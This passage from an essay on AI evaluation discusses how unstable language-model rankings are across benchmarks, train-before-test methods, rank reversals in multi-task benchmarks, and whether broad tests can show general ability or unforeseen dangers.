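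This is a problem for claims about human-level AI, which depend on levels of performance. A system that scores 88 against a human average of 82 might score 70 on a similar test. People's scores would change too, but the ImageNot result doesn't imply that they would stay below the system's, because the study compared only computer models.

Rankings of language models are less stable. In a comparison of 61 models on 24 benchmarks, the average agreement between two benchmarks was 0.52 on the Kendall's τ scale, where 1 means identical rankings. At that level, two benchmarks rank a pair of models in opposite orders in roughly 24% of cases. Hardt attributes this partly to training data. A weaker model may outscore a stronger one because it was trained on a lot of material resembling the test.

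Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, give every model the same extra training for a benchmark before testing it. The rankings then agree much better across benchmarks, and a single factor accounts for most of the differences between models. This is some of the best evidence for a general ranking, because the extra training reduces the advantage of having practised for a particular test. But the factor might still reflect model size or the total amount of training. The result also describes what a model could do after preparation, rather than what it does for someone who uses it today.

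Another problem with combining many different tasks is that the order of two models can depend on which other models are included. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares a benchmark to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Suppose model X beats model Y on three tasks and loses to it on two. X's average rank is 1.4 and Y's is 1.6, so X leads. Then a weaker model, Z, is added, which comes last on the first three tasks but finishes behind Y and ahead of X on the other two. X's average rank is now 1.8 and Y's is still 1.6, so Y leads, although neither model has changed.

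Averaging scores instead of ranks would avoid this reversal, but the result would depend on how the designers scale each task. Hardt says that more diverse tasks necessarily make a combined ranking more sensitive to irrelevant changes. Benchmarks of human-level ability need very diverse tasks, so their overall rankings are likely to be among the least stable.

### Unfamiliar tasks and unforeseen dangers

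Narrow tests cannot show a hospital how well a model will do a job that has no test. Defenders of broader benchmarks think this is a serious drawback. Burnham (2026), in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, says that a good benchmark measures more than whether AI can do one specific task. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* describes a meeting of experts who want to borrow methods from psychology because they think current benchmarks test particular tasks and knowledge well but miss the underlying traits.

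*Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right* argues that reasoning and solving unfamiliar problems help with most tasks and are necessary for many, especially those that could make AI transformative or dangerous. If models keep mastering narrow benchmarks, the scores alone cannot show whether the models have a broader ability or developers are just training them on one skill after another. A test of unfamiliar problems could help distinguish the two.

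However, the post goes too far in claiming that doing well on a well-designed test of this kind would be "impossible" without general problem-solving ability. The contest entry that scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 gives reason to doubt this. The post also assumes that being able to solve new problems implies being able to solve them generally.

The argument from danger is stronger. A government preparing for very capable systems can test whether a model helps with known threats, such as cyberattacks, but it can't write a test for a threat that nobody has thought of. If a new model has improved at many unrelated tasks, it has probably improved at some untested ones too, so a measure of breadth can serve as a warning. The government can use the measure this way without believing that general intelligence exists.

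It does need to know something about why the scores rose together, because training a model separately for each popular benchmark could raise them all and cause a false alarm. A model's score after training for the test is useful here, because someone who wanted to misuse the model could also train it first.

METR's November update falls between testing one task and testing everything. Its tasks range from writing code to judging arguments, but METR chose them all to help determine whether AI can speed up AI research. Governments could commission similar sets of tasks for other dangers, and they would have to decide which dangers to include.
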